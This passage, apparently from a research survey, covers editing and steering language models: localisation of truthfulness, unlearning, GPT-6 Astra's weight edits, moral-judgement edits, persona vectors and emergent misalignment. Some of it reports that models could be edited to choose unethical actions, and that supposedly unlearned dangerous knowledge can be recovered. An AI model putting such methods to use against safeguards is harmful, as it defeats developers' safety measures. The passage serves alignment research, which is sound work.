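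To remove this advantage, Wang and Veitch searched for the best possible edit at each set of heads. They trained the edit on pairs of answers to the same question, making the truthful answer more likely relative to the untruthful one. At each layer, the edit took the form

r_new = r + (a·o) × Σ W_h b_h

where r is the residual stream after the layer, o is the combined output of the layer's heads, and W_h is the matrix through which head h writes to the stream. Training finds a, which sets the strength of the edit for each input, and b_h, the vector added at head h. To confine the edit to certain heads, the researcher sets b_h to zero for all the others.

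With these better edits, the 16 selected heads did about as well as finetuning across all the heads, but 16 random heads very often did too. Wang and Veitch then tried editing 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time, and five of them matched the full finetuning. None of the five had an accurate probe. Several different heads are therefore each sufficient to control the behaviour, so none of them is unique in this respect.

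The edits are somewhat less local than "a single head" suggests. Only b_h is confined to the selected head, while a can read from all 32 heads in the layer. The edit therefore writes through one head, but its strength may depend on information from the others. This makes it less surprising that one head is enough, but it doesn't make the original inference valid, because the selected heads had the same advantage.

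The selected heads still had a small advantage on multiple-choice scores, which compare the probabilities of answers the researchers supply. These heads may be specially connected to how the model rates a given answer, rather than to what it writes. Wang and Veitch did not consider this rigorous evidence of localisation either.

### An intervention through a dormant pathway

An edit can also work through a part of the network that normally plays no role in the behaviour. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) described how in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* They studied a finer version of activation patching, in which a researcher copies only the part of an activation that lies along one direction. If h is the current activation, h′ is the activation from another prompt and v is a direction of length one, the patched activation is

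h_new = h + v(v·(h′ − h))

Researchers often use gradient descent to find the direction v that best produces the desired change in the output. A direction chosen this way may change the output as intended without representing the variable of interest.

Suppose a toy network receives a number x, computes three activations (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second plus the third. The output is always x, and it comes only from the third activation. The first activation also contains x but is disconnected, because it has no effect on the output. The second is dormant, because it could affect the output but is always zero.

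We now patch along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, a direction that leaves out the third activation. If the current input is 1 and the other input is 5, then h = (1, 0, 1) and h′ = (5, 0, 5). The patch gives h_new = (3, 2, 1), so the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, which is the answer for the other input. The difference between the inputs in the disconnected activation set the size of the patch, and the patch changed the output through the dormant activation. A researcher who looked only at the output would conclude that the network computes with this direction, even though it never uses it.

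Makelov and colleagues found such directions in real models, both in factual recall and in the task where GPT-2 completes a sentence with the right name. They also connected them with rank-one weight edits such as ROME's, which offers a mechanical explanation for the findings of Hase and colleagues. ROME finds its new value by gradient search, and the search does not require that value to resemble what the layer normally outputs, so the edit could well act through a direction that is dormant in ordinary recall.

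Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) disputed the diagnosis in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argued that the technical definition of an illusion, if applied strictly, would also rule out explanations that are intuitive and desirable. They attributed the illusions found in real models to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their interventions.

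The dispute is mostly about how to identify a misleading direction and how often one occurs in practice. Neither point affects the toy network, where the patch controls the output perfectly through a pathway the network never uses. Makelov and colleagues did not want to abandon the method, and they gave an example where it had worked. Researchers had already analysed the circuit for that task by other means, so there was independent reason to expect the variable at that location.

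### What to compare a successful edit with

The strength of a successful edit as evidence depends on how often edits succeed in the wrong places. One can express this as a ratio:

P(edit works | L stores B) / P(edit works | L does not store B)

A successful edit should multiply the odds that L stores B by this ratio. In the single-head experiment, edits fully succeeded at five of 24 random heads, or about 21%. Even if an edit at the right head were certain to work, a success would multiply the odds by at most 4.8. For a head picked at random from 1,024, that raises the probability from about 0.1% to about 0.5%. ROME's success rates in GPT-J were so similar across layers that the ratio there is close to 1, so a successful edit is hardly any evidence of where the fact is stored. These are rough figures from small samples, but they show why even an impressive edit needs to be compared with edits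 at other locations.

Méloux and colleagues make a general case for such comparisons. The "dead salmon" in their title refers to a 2009 brain-imaging experiment in which researchers showed a dead salmon photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it ran very many tests without correcting for how many would succeed by chance. Méloux and colleagues produced a similar result with a BERT model whose weights were random. They gave it 300 sentences from film reviews, and its activations appeared to contain information about whether each review was positive.

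Correcting for multiple tests removes the simplest errors of this kind. A more persistent problem is overdetermination, in which several mechanisms are each enough to produce the same behaviour. Experiments can then support several incompatible explanations equally well, and more data of the same kind will not show which is right. Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers report all the explanations that fit, with a measure of uncertainty, and design new interventions to separate them. For truthfulness in Alpaca, that would mean reporting a set of heads that work, without claiming that any one of them is the site.

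They also recommend running the whole analysis on a system that cannot contain the supposed mechanism. A researcher can randomise all the weights or only one block, shuffle the labels, or rotate the activations at the layer in question. Twenty randomised versions can be enough, because the smallest p-value the test can then give is 1/21, which is below the conventional threshold of 0.05.

However, the comparison has to match the claim. Testing a method on a network with random weights can show whether it finds structure where there is none, but not whether head 12 matters more than head 13 in a trained network. That requires comparing equally good edits at both heads. Wang and Veitch's first comparison used randomly chosen heads but was still misleading because the edits at those heads were worse.

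Overdetermination also makes tests of necessity unreliable, because another component may take over the work of a disabled one. Méloux and colleagues call this the "hydra effect". Disabling a component can also wrongly suggest that it computes a result when it only passes on one computed elsewhere, as the late layers of LLaDA do for facts.

Some researchers think a network implements one particular algorithm and aim to find it. Others want only an explanation good enough to predict and control the model. Méloux and colleagues side with the second group but point out that the first group needs their controls at least as much. Nobody can claim to have found the true algorithm while several rivals fit the evidence equally well. They exempt exploratory work from these controls because it is meant to generate hypotheses.

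### Hidden knowledge and erased knowledge

If an edit is meant to make a model answer "Rome", it hardly matters that some layers still favour "Paris", as long as the final answer is "Rome". It matters more in unlearning, where a developer wants to remove knowledge from a model, such as a private address or the details of a dangerous procedure. An edit that only outweighs the old answer leaves it in the model, where someone may be able to retrieve it.

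In the notation used for the two cities, the editor can hide "Paris" by adding a single vector d that counteracts it, but a prompt or a little further training that weakens d will bring the answer back. To erase "Paris", the editor has to change every m that contributes to it.

Baser and colleagues found that edited models can still hold the original facts, since 16 trained input vectors restored most of the original answers. Deeb and Roger tested unlearning more directly in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024). They finetuned models on some of the facts the models had supposedly lost, then tested them on the others, which nobody could have guessed from the ones used in training. The models regained 88% of their accuracy from before unlearning. The finetuning could not have taught them facts it did not contain, so those facts must have remained in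 the weights.

Studies that look inside unlearned models support the same conclusion. *Intrinsic Evaluation of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2024) examined MLP value vectors closely associated with particular concepts. Common unlearning methods barely changed these vectors but mostly stopped the model from using them. Directly damaging the vectors removed more of the knowledge and made it harder to recover with adversarial prompts.

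Knowledge may also survive in parts of the model that the edit did not change. Most methods for erasing a concept change the MLP layers but not the token embeddings, the vectors that the model looks up before the first layer. These embeddings also carry information about the concept, so editing them as well makes the removal more complete and the knowledge harder to relearn. A model that no longer answers a direct question about a fact may also still reveal it in a different kind of task.

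The choice of which components to train does seem to matter here. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Phillip Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) compared several ways of making that choice when removing or changing a fact. Some methods, including causal tracing, select components by their effect on the output. Another uses what researchers know about the stages of recall to select the MLP layers that look up a subject's properties. They tested these methods on CounterFact and on sports facts like those Nanda and colleagues had studied.

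Changing the lookup layers worked better than the alternatives. The change carried over to other question and answer formats, it caused fewer side effects, and the models were slower to relearn the old facts. It also did more to disturb the information that probes could find inside the network.

Hase and colleagues, by contrast, found that tracing was of no use even for erasing facts, but they used a different test. They scored an erasure by how far the true answer's probability fell, so a hidden answer could pass as easily as an erased one. Guo, Syed and colleagues tested whether the answer came back. They also used an account of how recall works to choose which sites to edit, whereas Hase and colleagues used the size of a site's effect on the output. The two results are compatible if changing almost any layer can override a fact, while removing it for good requires changing the layers that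 supply it.

This gives a better reason to look for the site of a behaviour than the success of an edit does. It also suggests a better test: if a theory about where a model keeps a fact is right, changes at that site should be harder to reverse than equally strong changes elsewhere.

Another approach is to decide where knowledge will go before the model learns it. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* described a pretraining method that isolates dual-use knowledge, which has both harmless and dangerous applications, in particular modules that developers can then switch on or off. Because the training sets where the knowledge should be, developers don't have to locate it through experiments on the finished model, but they still have to check that it stayed there. Anthropic has not tried the method at the scale of its largest models, and it measured success by how well a model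 predicts text, not by what the model can do. Some dangerous abilities may also be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them.

### A weight edit by GPT-6 Astra

In November 2026, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues at MIT reported experiments in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra edited the weights of other networks. The best known involved Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model. Astra received practice problems, access to the weights through Python, and permission to run the model on 50 batches of problems, but it could not train the model. Franzen (2026) reports in *'Like gene editing for neural networks'* that the work took 80 Python runs and 20.3 hours, including nearly five hours spent waiting for a service to come back.

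The final edit changed 131,072 weights in two layers, or 0.016% of the total. The model's score on MATH-500, a test of 500 competition problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. The edit's success does not show that the model's mathematical ability comes from those two layers.

Astra had found a fault in Qwen's "thinking" mode, where the model reasons at length before answering. On 93% of the MATH-500 problems, Qwen repeated itself until it ran out of space, even with a limit of 32,768 tokens. Astra traced the repetition to a single direction that the MLPs in layers 15 and 19 write into the residual stream, and altered their weights to subtract it. The share of answers that hit the limit fell to 33.1%. Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, concludes from the published logs that the edit removed an obstacle and added no mathematical ability, and the MIT researchers agree.

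The other scores support this reading. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, rose from 13.8% to 67.1%, and the score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions, rose from 21.0% to 62.3%. Improving the model's mathematical ability would not obviously triple its score for following instructions, but a model that stops looping will do better at anything that requires a finished answer. Astra also tried to improve Gemma 3 270M, a Google model that rarely loops, but raised its MATH-500 score only from 6.8% to 7.7% at best.

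The clearest evidence comes from switching the thinking mode off, which prevents the loops without changing any weights. An independent replication by Jonathan Coletti, described in Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026), gave these MATH-500 scores:

| | Thinking on | Thinking off |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 7.4% | 45.8% |
| Edited model | 50.2% | 43.6% |

The unedited model could already solve almost half the problems. With thinking off, the edit lowered its score by 2.2 points (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 4.3). Another user who tested the unedited model with Qwen's recommended settings for this mode scored it between 44.0% and 51.7%, depending on how he counted answers, and only 6 of about 2,000 answers reached the length limit. Qwen's developers leave thinking off by default and warn that this model is prone to loops. The MIT researchers correctly reply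 that changing the setting avoids the fault but does not repair the weights.

Even the loops could be repaired in more than one way. Novaknown describes how Nathan Barry turned the edit into a standard optimisation problem. Using Astra's layers and direction, he matched Astra's result while changing only about 16,290 weights, so the particular set of weights was not unique. The direction may not have been unique either, since the model scored 47.8% with one he chose himself.

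Removing the direction reduced the repetition and raised the scores, so Astra's edit establishes control over the loops and gives a fairly good account of what causes them. It is less certain how reliably Astra can find such faults, because there was only one attempt at each budget, and with 10 or 25 batches the model still looped on more than 86% of the problems and scored no higher than 14.1%. All the experiment shows about the model's mathematical ability is that it was somewhere in the unedited weights and remained after this direction was removed.

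Anyone who had tested Qwen only in thinking mode would have wrongly concluded that it could not do this kind of mathematics, when changing 0.016% of its weights was enough to make it do so. The same could be true of a model that has supposedly unlearned some dangerous knowledge. We could then tell little from its failure to answer about how much work it would take to make it answer again, particularly now that an AI system can search for the necessary change.

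Some of Astra's other edits show more control than understanding. In one experiment, a trained network had to back a simulated car up before driving it over a jump, and it failed in all 256 trials. Astra changed 3.5% of its weights without running any code, and the network then succeeded in all 1,024 test trials. Astra also wrote networks from scratch. Its network for the game Breakout scored 517.4 points, compared with 25.3 for one the researchers had trained. As Maier explains, Astra first worked out a strategy, such as moving the paddle to where the ball will land, and then expressed it as weights. The mechanism of this network is known because Astra designed it, but that does not show how a trained network plays Breakout.

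Reading trained weights gave mixed results. In three small language models, Astra used a method published by human researchers to identify the attention heads that copy earlier text, and its list exactly matched the heads found by measurement. A claim to understand a mechanism needs this kind of evidence, a prediction checked against the facts. But Astra failed in all four attempts to tell from the weights alone which of two models had learned to flatter its users. It chose correctly in all three attempts when it could also see the models' attention patterns on texts it had picked, though guessing would produce that result one time in eight.

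## Editing moral judgements and steering character traits

A language model can express a moral view by completing "Cheating on an exam illustrates" with "dishonesty". It can also choose between actions in a described dilemma, such as sharing the credit for a group project or exaggerating its own contribution. Neither shows that the model has an honest disposition, a stable tendency to behave honestly across many tasks, including ones that never mention honesty. When OpenAI trained a model on documents about how AIs behave, for example, the model's answers to multiple-choice questions changed but its average conduct as an agent did not.

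Researchers have used fact editors such as ROME on moral sentences and dilemmas. To change dispositions, they have more often trained the whole model or altered its activations while it runs.

### Moral judgements as triples

*CounterMoral* (Ripa and Davies, 2026) adapts the format of the CounterFact dataset to moral judgements. Each triple consists of an action, a verb and a judgement, such as (cheating on an exam, illustrates, dishonesty), and an edit replaces the judgement with a less usual one, such as "creativity". The dataset covers four ethical theories. Deontology judges actions by rules, utilitarianism judges them by their effects on well-being, virtue ethics looks at character, and care ethics looks at relationships. GPT-4 wrote the material, listing 30 broad actions for each theory, such as keeping promises, and then ten specific versions of each action, such as keeping a promise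 to a friend under difficult circumstances.

They edited GPT-2 XL with five methods, including IKE, which leaves the weights alone and puts examples of the new judgement in the prompt. The table shows how often the new judgement became the model's top prediction, averaged over the 1,200 specific actions:

| Method | Prompt used for the edit | Action reworded | Verb reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finetuning of one layer | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
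| ROME | 1.00 | 0.27 | 0.79 |
| SERAC | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| IKE | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| LoRA | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.93 |

ROME scores low on reworded actions because it ties the edit to a key computed from one phrase. The method needs a subject, and Ripa and Davies used the action phrase, so ROME took its key from the activations at the phrase's last token. "Cheating on an exam exemplifies" changes the verb but keeps the phrase, so it produces the same key and receives the full edit. "Committing academic dishonesty illustrates" describes much the same act but produces a different key, so it receives only the share of the edit given by the overlap between the two keys, like the Louvre in the two-dimensional example. That overlap was a fault in the Louvre's case, and ROME's formula is designed to reduce it, but here the editor wants the change to reach every description of cheating.

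This weakness is hard to see with facts about people and places, because the usual rewordings keep the name. When a rewording does change a person's name, it uses one of a few aliases, which the model has probably seen used interchangeably. This may be why ROME did well on aliases in RippleEdits. An action has no fixed name and can be described in many more ways.

LoRA can respond to whatever the descriptions of an action have in common, because it isn't tied to one phrase. Ripa and Davies suggest that LoRA's success may mean moral reasoning is more distributed across the model's parameters than factual knowledge is. Their results don't establish this, because ROME's fixed key already explains most of its failure, and a successful edit is weak evidence of where anything is stored.

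LoRA could also have scored well by making "creativity" more likely after almost any action. Ripa and Davies tested for this spillover by measuring how much the probability of the original judgement changed for ten similar actions, and the average change was below 0.003 for every method. But a prompt such as "Neglecting duties demonstrates" has many reasonable endings, so each may start with a very low probability, and a word that starts at 0.001 cannot fall by more than 0.001. Ripa and Davies describe the test as limited.

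Some of these edits also probably do not change a moral judgement. One changes what confessing to a mistake demonstrates from "accountability" to "self-incrimination", and another changes what funding wildlife conservation protects from "biodiversity" to "tourism". A person could accept both versions of either sentence without changing their mind about whether to confess or whom to fund.

### One edited dilemma and its effects elsewhere

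Choosing between actions is a better test because the options usually conflict. Huang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword*, tried to change such choices with a family of techniques they call Behavior Editing. Some edits take a scenario as the subject and an action as the new object, while others take an action as the subject and a verdict on it as the new object. They tested the edits on 1,001 scenarios from ten datasets, ranging from everyday manners to dilemmas with no clear answer.

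In one scenario, a student discussing a finished group project can either exaggerate their own contribution or credit the other members. A benevolent edit makes the model choose the better option, and a malicious edit makes it choose the worse one. ROME and a form of finetuning were highly effective at both kinds of edit on open models.

Huang and colleagues could not access the weights of 20 proprietary models, so they put the desired behaviour in the prompt instead. This worked much better for benevolent edits than for malicious ones. Newer models such as Claude 3.7 and OpenAI's o3 resisted malicious prompts better than Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o did.

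Huang and colleagues make the more surprising claim that a single edit can shift a model's moral behaviour in general. They edited a model on one scenario, then tested it on others, measuring moral accuracy as the share of answers that matched the datasets' labels. The edits moved accuracy in the intended direction across several models and datasets, and changes to the weights had a larger effect than prompts.

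By the study's own definition, though, an edit should leave the model's answers to all other inputs unchanged. If an edit to a fact had a wider effect, that would count as poor specificity. When the Louvre edit by Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues also affected the response to a prompt about Obama's birthplace, nobody took this as a change in the model's general view of geography.

An edit that makes a model answer "B" to the question about the group project may also make "B" more likely everywhere else. Suppose, with invented figures, that the model originally chose the better option in 95% of dilemmas, and that this option is A in half of them. If the edited model always answers "B", its moral accuracy falls to 50%, even though it has only acquired a preference for a letter. An edit could similarly make the verdict "wrong" more likely after every action.

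With balanced labels, a model that always gives the same answer scores about 50%, so accuracy far below that, or a rise from 70% to 90%, would need another explanation. The model might, for example, be choosing whichever option sounds worse or imitating a dishonest character. To narrow the possibilities, researchers could swap the order of the options, edit the answer to a question with no moral content and see whether moral accuracy changes as much, and give the model a task in which it could benefit from dishonesty. Exaggerating its contribution in a real project report would be much better evidence of a changed disposition than its choice of letter.

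Moral accuracy also depends on the labels. In one of the ambiguous dilemmas, a family asks a doctor to end the life of a terminally ill patient who can no longer speak. The dataset labels refusing as the good action. Many people would disagree, so a model that moves away from this label has not necessarily become less ethical.

Huang and colleagues also report that the edits did little harm to general abilities. In Llama 3 8B, scores on four standard tests changed by at most 1.2 percentage points. But the unedited model scored only 62.2% on BoolQ, about what it would get by always answering "True". It also scored 99.6% on GSM8K without showing its working, which is implausibly high for a model of this size. These tests may therefore not have been able to detect moderate damage.

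### Computing a steering vector

A steering vector changes a model's activations but not its weights. Most work on steering assumes that a concept or behaviour corresponds to a direction in activation space, as *Qwen-Scope* (2026) explains. If so, adding that direction to the residual stream should move the model towards the behaviour.

The usual way to find the direction is to collect examples that differ mainly in the behaviour of interest. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026), a study of diffusion language models, gives the standard formula:

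v = mean(h with the behaviour) − mean(h without it)

Here h is the activation vector at a chosen layer. The researcher normally scales v to length one and adds it while the model runs:

h_new = h + αv

The number α sets the strength, and a negative value pushes the model away from the behaviour.

In an invented example, two questions, one about politics and one about cooking, each have a flattering answer and a frank one. The activations for politics are (5, 3) for the flattering answer and (5, 1) for the frank one. For cooking, they are (1, 4) and (1, 2). The averages are (3, 3.5) for flattery and (3, 1.5) for frankness, so their difference is (0, 2), or (0, 1) after scaling. The first number cancels out because it reflects the topic, which is the same for both answers to a question.

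Only what the two sets of answers share will cancel, so if the flattering answers are also longer or more cheerful, the vector will include length and cheerfulness. The choice of layer matters too. *SAE features for refusal and sycophancy steering vectors* describes a similar calculation for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. It compared multiple-choice answers that agreed with the user with ones that did not. Layer 20 gave the best vectors, although the researchers judged this by reading the outputs.

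A researcher can also find a direction by training a probe to separate the two sets and using its weights, by picking a matching feature from a sparse autoencoder, or by using gradient descent to search for the vector that best produces the wanted text. Directions also matter for behaviours that developers add deliberately, such as refusing harmful requests, which depends largely on a single direction.

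### Persona vectors

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) applied this method to character traits, partly because a chatbot's personality can change in ways its developers do not intend. xAI's Grok, for instance, briefly called itself "MechaHitler".

The researchers extracted vectors for seven traits: evil, sycophancy, hallucination (making up facts), optimism, impoliteness, apathy and humour. For each trait, they gave the model contrasting instructions, such as "You are evil" and "You are helpful", had it answer the same questions under both, and took the difference in its activations. This method did not require a collection of evil or humorous texts.

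Developers can use a persona vector to measure a trait as well as to change it. The dot product v·h shows how far the current activations point in the trait's direction, and they can track it during a conversation or training. But the vector comes from a model that was following an instruction, so a vector for evil may represent playing an evil character, and a model could behave just as harmfully without playing one.

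The most unusual use was to prevent a model from becoming evil when trained on bad data. *Persona vectors* describes adding the evil vector to the model's activations throughout that training and removing it afterwards, which the researchers compare to a vaccine. Training on bad data pushes the model in the evil direction. If the added vector already supplies that shift, there is less pressure on the weights to change.

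Suppose, for example, that the data favour a shift of 4 units along v. Without intervention, training changes the weights until they produce all 4. If the researcher adds 3 units during training, the weights need to produce only 1, which is all that remains once the researcher removes the vector. This assumes that the two sources of the shift add up, which may be only roughly true in a real network.

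In experiments, the method kept the model's behaviour good after training on data that would otherwise have given it bad traits, with little or no drop in its MMLU score. Jose and Stastny similarly used a prompt to stop a model that had learned to cheat from becoming misaligned in other ways. In both cases, a temporary intervention accounts for the bad behaviour during training, so the model can fit the data without changing its general character.

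### Emergent misalignment

The clearest evidence that a narrow change can alter broad behaviour comes from ordinary finetuning. Betley and colleagues finetuned GPT-4o to write insecure code, and it then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment. This result makes the general effect reported for Behavior Editing more plausible, though that effect would still need its own controls.

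In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026) found emergent misalignment in a wider range of conditions: after finetuning on various synthetic datasets, after reinforcement learning on reasoning models, and in models without safety training. To look for the cause, they used a sparse autoencoder to compare a model's internal features before and after finetuning. The features they linked to the misalignment resembled personas, kinds of character that the model can adopt.

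OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* explains the procedure in more detail. The autoencoder had about two million features and was trained on activations from a middle layer of the GPT-4o base model. The researchers ran the model on a small set of open-ended prompts before and after it learned to give bad advice, then ranked the features by how much their activation had changed. Earlier work had focused on the features that rose most, but here the researchers examined the 1,000 that fell most and used steering to test whether these affected the misalignment. Features associated with a helpful assistant suppressed it. Bad training data can therefore make a model misbehave by weakening its usual character as well as by strengthening a bad one.

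Similar features exist in much smaller models. Researchers trained autoencoders with 131,072 features on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using 500 million activations, and found features for villains and gaslighting that became more active in misaligned versions of the models. The features may also help clean training data. In another experiment, removing the training examples closest to toxic features reduced misalignment by 34.5%, far more than removing examples at random.

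A feature's activation can change without the feature causing the behaviour, so all these methods need an intervention as a second step. OpenAI has also tried finding features with only the misaligned model. This method generates good and bad continuations of the same text and estimates how much each feature contributed to the bad ones. As a separate check, the researchers then steer with the highest-ranked features and grade the new answers.

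*Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* found one direction that controls the effect. Adding it to an ordinary chat model made the model give misaligned answers, and removing it from a misaligned model almost eliminated them. The direction came from a single finetuned version of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, but removing it also reduced misalignment in versions finetuned on different data and with larger LoRA adapters. The direction is therefore not tied to the wording of one dataset.

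The same study found a second direction that also produces misalignment. It came from another misaligned model, made with a rank-one LoRA adapter, the smallest possible. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.04, which means they were nearly perpendicular, about 88 degrees apart. Later layers may turn one into the other, or the model may have several ways to produce the same behaviour. As with truthfulness in Alpaca, finding a vector that controls a trait does not show that it is the only one.

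### Pushing a single neuron

Researchers may not need to train or compute a steering vector, because the fixed output vectors of a model's MLP neurons already provide hundreds of thousands of directions. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested whether these work as steering vectors in open models. Either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons, based on the passages that activated them most, automated descriptions of those passages, and the words that the Jacobian lens linked to their output.

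The chosen neurons steered the models about as well as trained methods did, without any labelled examples. They usually detected harmful text better than a keyword search did, but not as well as classifiers trained for the job. Shone and Dunlap also found the neurons behind trained behaviours, including emergent misalignment, by comparing each neuron in a finetuned model with the same neuron in the original. Finetuning had mostly reused functions that the neurons already had from pretraining.

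The companion study found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. The two experiments use different interventions, so they don't show that traits are more localised than facts. Switching off one neuron that promotes "France" leaves all the others that promote it active. Steering adds a large amount of one neuron's output, which can outweigh the output of the others. A fair comparison would use the same intervention for both facts and traits, either steering or disabling neurons.

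Pushing a single neuron can change what a model says it is. The independent *Neuron Persona Library* pushed each of the 442,368 MLP neurons in Qwen3-8B, one at a time, once up and once down, and asked the model, "Who are you?" Normally it replies that it is Qwen, a language model from Alibaba Cloud. In 34,220 of the 884,736 cases (3.9%), it claimed to be someone or something other than an AI. For example, it answered, "I am a smallpox virus," when neuron 271 in layer 7 was pushed up.

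The size of each push was

c = ±α · r / ‖w‖

where w is the neuron's output vector, ‖w‖ is its length, and r is the typical length of the residual stream at that layer. Multiplying w by c gives a vector of length αr. The first attempt used α = 1.25, so the added vector was longer than everything the model had computed up to that point. If the two are perpendicular, the result lies closer to the neuron's direction than to the original one. The intervention is small in the sense that it involves one neuron, but it is an enormous change to the activations.

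Another model, Claude Haiku 5.5, judged the replies. If a reply was incoherent, the creators tried again at 1, 0.75 and 0.5 times r. They needed nearly 1.9 million replies, more than two per case, so strong pushes often broke the model's output. The results are also somewhat unstable. When the creators reran 580 clear personas with the prompts grouped differently, 536 came back in the same form. Every result also comes from a single question. A model that says it is a virus may still solve an equation or write an email as usual, so the library catalogues self-descriptions and does not measure dispositions.

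Liu (2026), in *Leverage Is Not Reach*, proposes a theory of when such pushes work. It uses the same ratio, r divided by ‖w‖, as a budget for how much of one neuron's output the model can absorb and still write coherently. If a behaviour appears at 40% of the budget and the text becomes incoherent at 90%, the neuron can control the behaviour across the wide range in between. If the behaviour would need 110%, the text becomes incoherent first, however strongly the neuron is connected to that behaviour.

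### Does a direction stand for a trait?

A vector can steer a model successfully without behaving like the model's own representation of a trait. If it were such a representation, a larger α should produce more of the trait, and adding two vectors should combine two traits. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, built counterexamples to both predictions. He trained one vector that steered a model towards four different tasks, including writing with negative sentiment, depending only on the vector's strength. He also trained two vectors that each steered towards one task, but whose sum steered towards an unrelated third.

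A tiny network shows how this can happen. Let x be the strength of the push, and let two behaviours depend on

A = max(0, x) − 2·max(0, x − 1) + max(0, x − 2)

B = max(0, x − 2)

At x = 1, A is 1 and B is 0. At x = 3, A is 0 and B is 1. The direction is the same in both cases, but the later layers respond to it differently.

One objection is that Hewitt found these vectors by gradient descent, so they may be artificial in a way that an average of real activations is not. He replies that averages in spaces with thousands of dimensions are odd objects too, and that vectors found by gradient descent steer better while preserving the quality of the text. His experiments show that such directions exist, but not how common they are. The directions for misalignment and for the seven persona traits may well behave more regularly over a useful range. Anyone who relies on one should still test it at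 the exact strength and in the exact combination they plan to use.

### Prompting, finetuning and steering compared

The simplest way to change a model's character is to ask it to behave differently. AxBench, a 2025 benchmark, compared this with other methods on two Gemma 2 models, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. Each method had to make a model bring a given concept into its replies to ordinary instructions. Another model rated every reply on three things: whether the concept was present, whether the reply followed the instruction, and whether it was fluent. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) gives the formula for the combined score:

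score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

This is a harmonic mean, like the one Meng and colleagues used for fact edits. If a reply scored 2 for the concept, 2 for the instruction and 0.5 for fluency, the ordinary average would be 1.5, but the combined score would be 3 / (0.5 + 0.5 + 2) = 1. The formula therefore penalises the most common side effect of steering, which is that steering strong enough to change the behaviour also damages the text.

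Prompting was the best method for steering, and finetuning came second. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive. The difference between two averages was among the best methods for detecting a concept, so a direction that detects a concept well is not necessarily the best way to produce it.

Later work has narrowed or reversed the gap. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) trains a steering method to imitate the changes that a prompt causes in a model's activations. On two parts of AxBench, the method scored higher than prompting, several versions of LoRA and the strongest earlier steering methods. It also outperformed adding the same vector at every token, which suggests that prompts work partly because their influence varies from token to token.

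*Steering LLMs?* argues that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines after all. It tried 20 strengths for each feature, from 100 to 575, and kept the one with the best combined score. This is reasonable if features need different strengths, but it makes the result depend on careful tuning, which a user would have to repeat for a new trait.

AxBench is a limited guide to character. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) notes that the benchmark's concepts come from sparse autoencoder features and are often very specific, and that its prompts were not chosen to test them. Working a narrow topic into a reply is a different task from staying honest through a week of work. AxBench also does not measure whether a change lasts. Slocum and colleagues found that models often gave up a prompted belief when someone argued against it. A user cannot argue directly with a steering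 vector, because it is not part of the text, but a score on one reply does not show whether a steered trait survives such pressure better than a prompted one.

Steering can have side effects other than reduced fluency, and these need separate tests. A vector meant to reduce flattery might also make a model cold or less willing to admit mistakes, and neither change would necessarily lower its score on a general knowledge test. Researchers have started to build broader tests, including those in *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026).

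### A fact edit as a conditional push

Fact editing and steering are closer mathematically than they look. Any rank-one edit changes a matrix W to W + usᵀ, where u and s are two vectors. For an input k, the layer's output becomes

(W + usᵀ)k = Wk + (s·k)u

The edit adds the fixed direction u, scaled by s·k, which depends on the input. In ROME, s·k is 1 for the edited subject and small for common kinds of other input. An ordinary steering vector is scaled by a constant α instead, so its strength is the same for every input. A neuron also adds a fixed direction scaled by an amount that depends on the input, which is its activation.

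This accounts for much of the difference between the results for facts and for traits. An edit that changes where a model places the Eiffel Tower should not also move the Louvre, and much of the work on fact editing has gone into making edits more selective. A trait such as flattery should change in nearly every conversation, so editing it doesn't require that precision, and one vector can have a broad effect. ROME's selectivity becomes a handicap for traits, as it did when *CounterMoral* described the same action in different words. So far, prompting, finetuning and steering have changed broad traits best, and none of them was designed to edit single facts.

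GPT-6 Astra's edit to a small Qwen model falls between the two. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"*, showed that although Astra changed the weights, the edit is equivalent to steering along a fixed direction, with a strength that depends linearly on the current activations. Astra computed the direction in the usual way, by comparing examples with and without repetition. It used short artificial examples, which worked substantially better than the Qwen model's own long outputs, perhaps because the two kinds of example differed in little besides the repetition.

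Wang, Hsu and colleagues then kept Astra's direction and trained only the part that sets how hard to push, which corresponds to s. This improved the edit further. Controlling when the push was applied helped even with a fault as general as repetition.

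## Whether factual recall can stand in for goals and values

Thibodeau studied ROME hoping that engineers could one day replace what a capable model is searching for, much as ROME replaces the city a model gives as a tower's location. That hope can rest on any of three claims, which people often fail to distinguish.

The alignment claim is that editing facts can itself make a model pursue what its developers intend. The test-bed claim is that methods that work best on facts will also work best on goals, so researchers can develop them on facts first. The storage claim is that a network stores and retrieves goals the same way as facts.

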